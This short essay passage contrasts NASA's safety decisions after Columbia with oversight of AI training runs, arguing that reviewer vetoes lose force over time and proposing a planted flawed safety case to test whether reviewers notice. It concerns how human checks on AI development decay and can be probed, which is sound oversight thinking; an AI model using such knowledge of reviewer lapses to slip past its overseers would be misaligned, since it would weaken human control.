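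NASA's own conduct offers modest evidence that safeguards can work. In 2003 its managers would not ask for a photograph of Columbia's wing, but in 2024, facing a similar question about a damaged spacecraft, the agency chose the slower and more embarrassing option of bringing the crew home on SpaceX's capsule. Bill Nelson, then the administrator, had flown on the shuttle mission just before Challenger's and cited both lost crews when he announced the decision. Memory of those losses may therefore deserve as much credit as procedure, and having another capsule available made caution easier.

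Oversight procedures become less effective over time. If OpenAI's reviewers go two years without using a veto, the training runs may have been safe, or the reviewers may have stopped checking them carefully. Planting a flawed safety case among the real ones would be an easy way to test whether the reviewers would notice.
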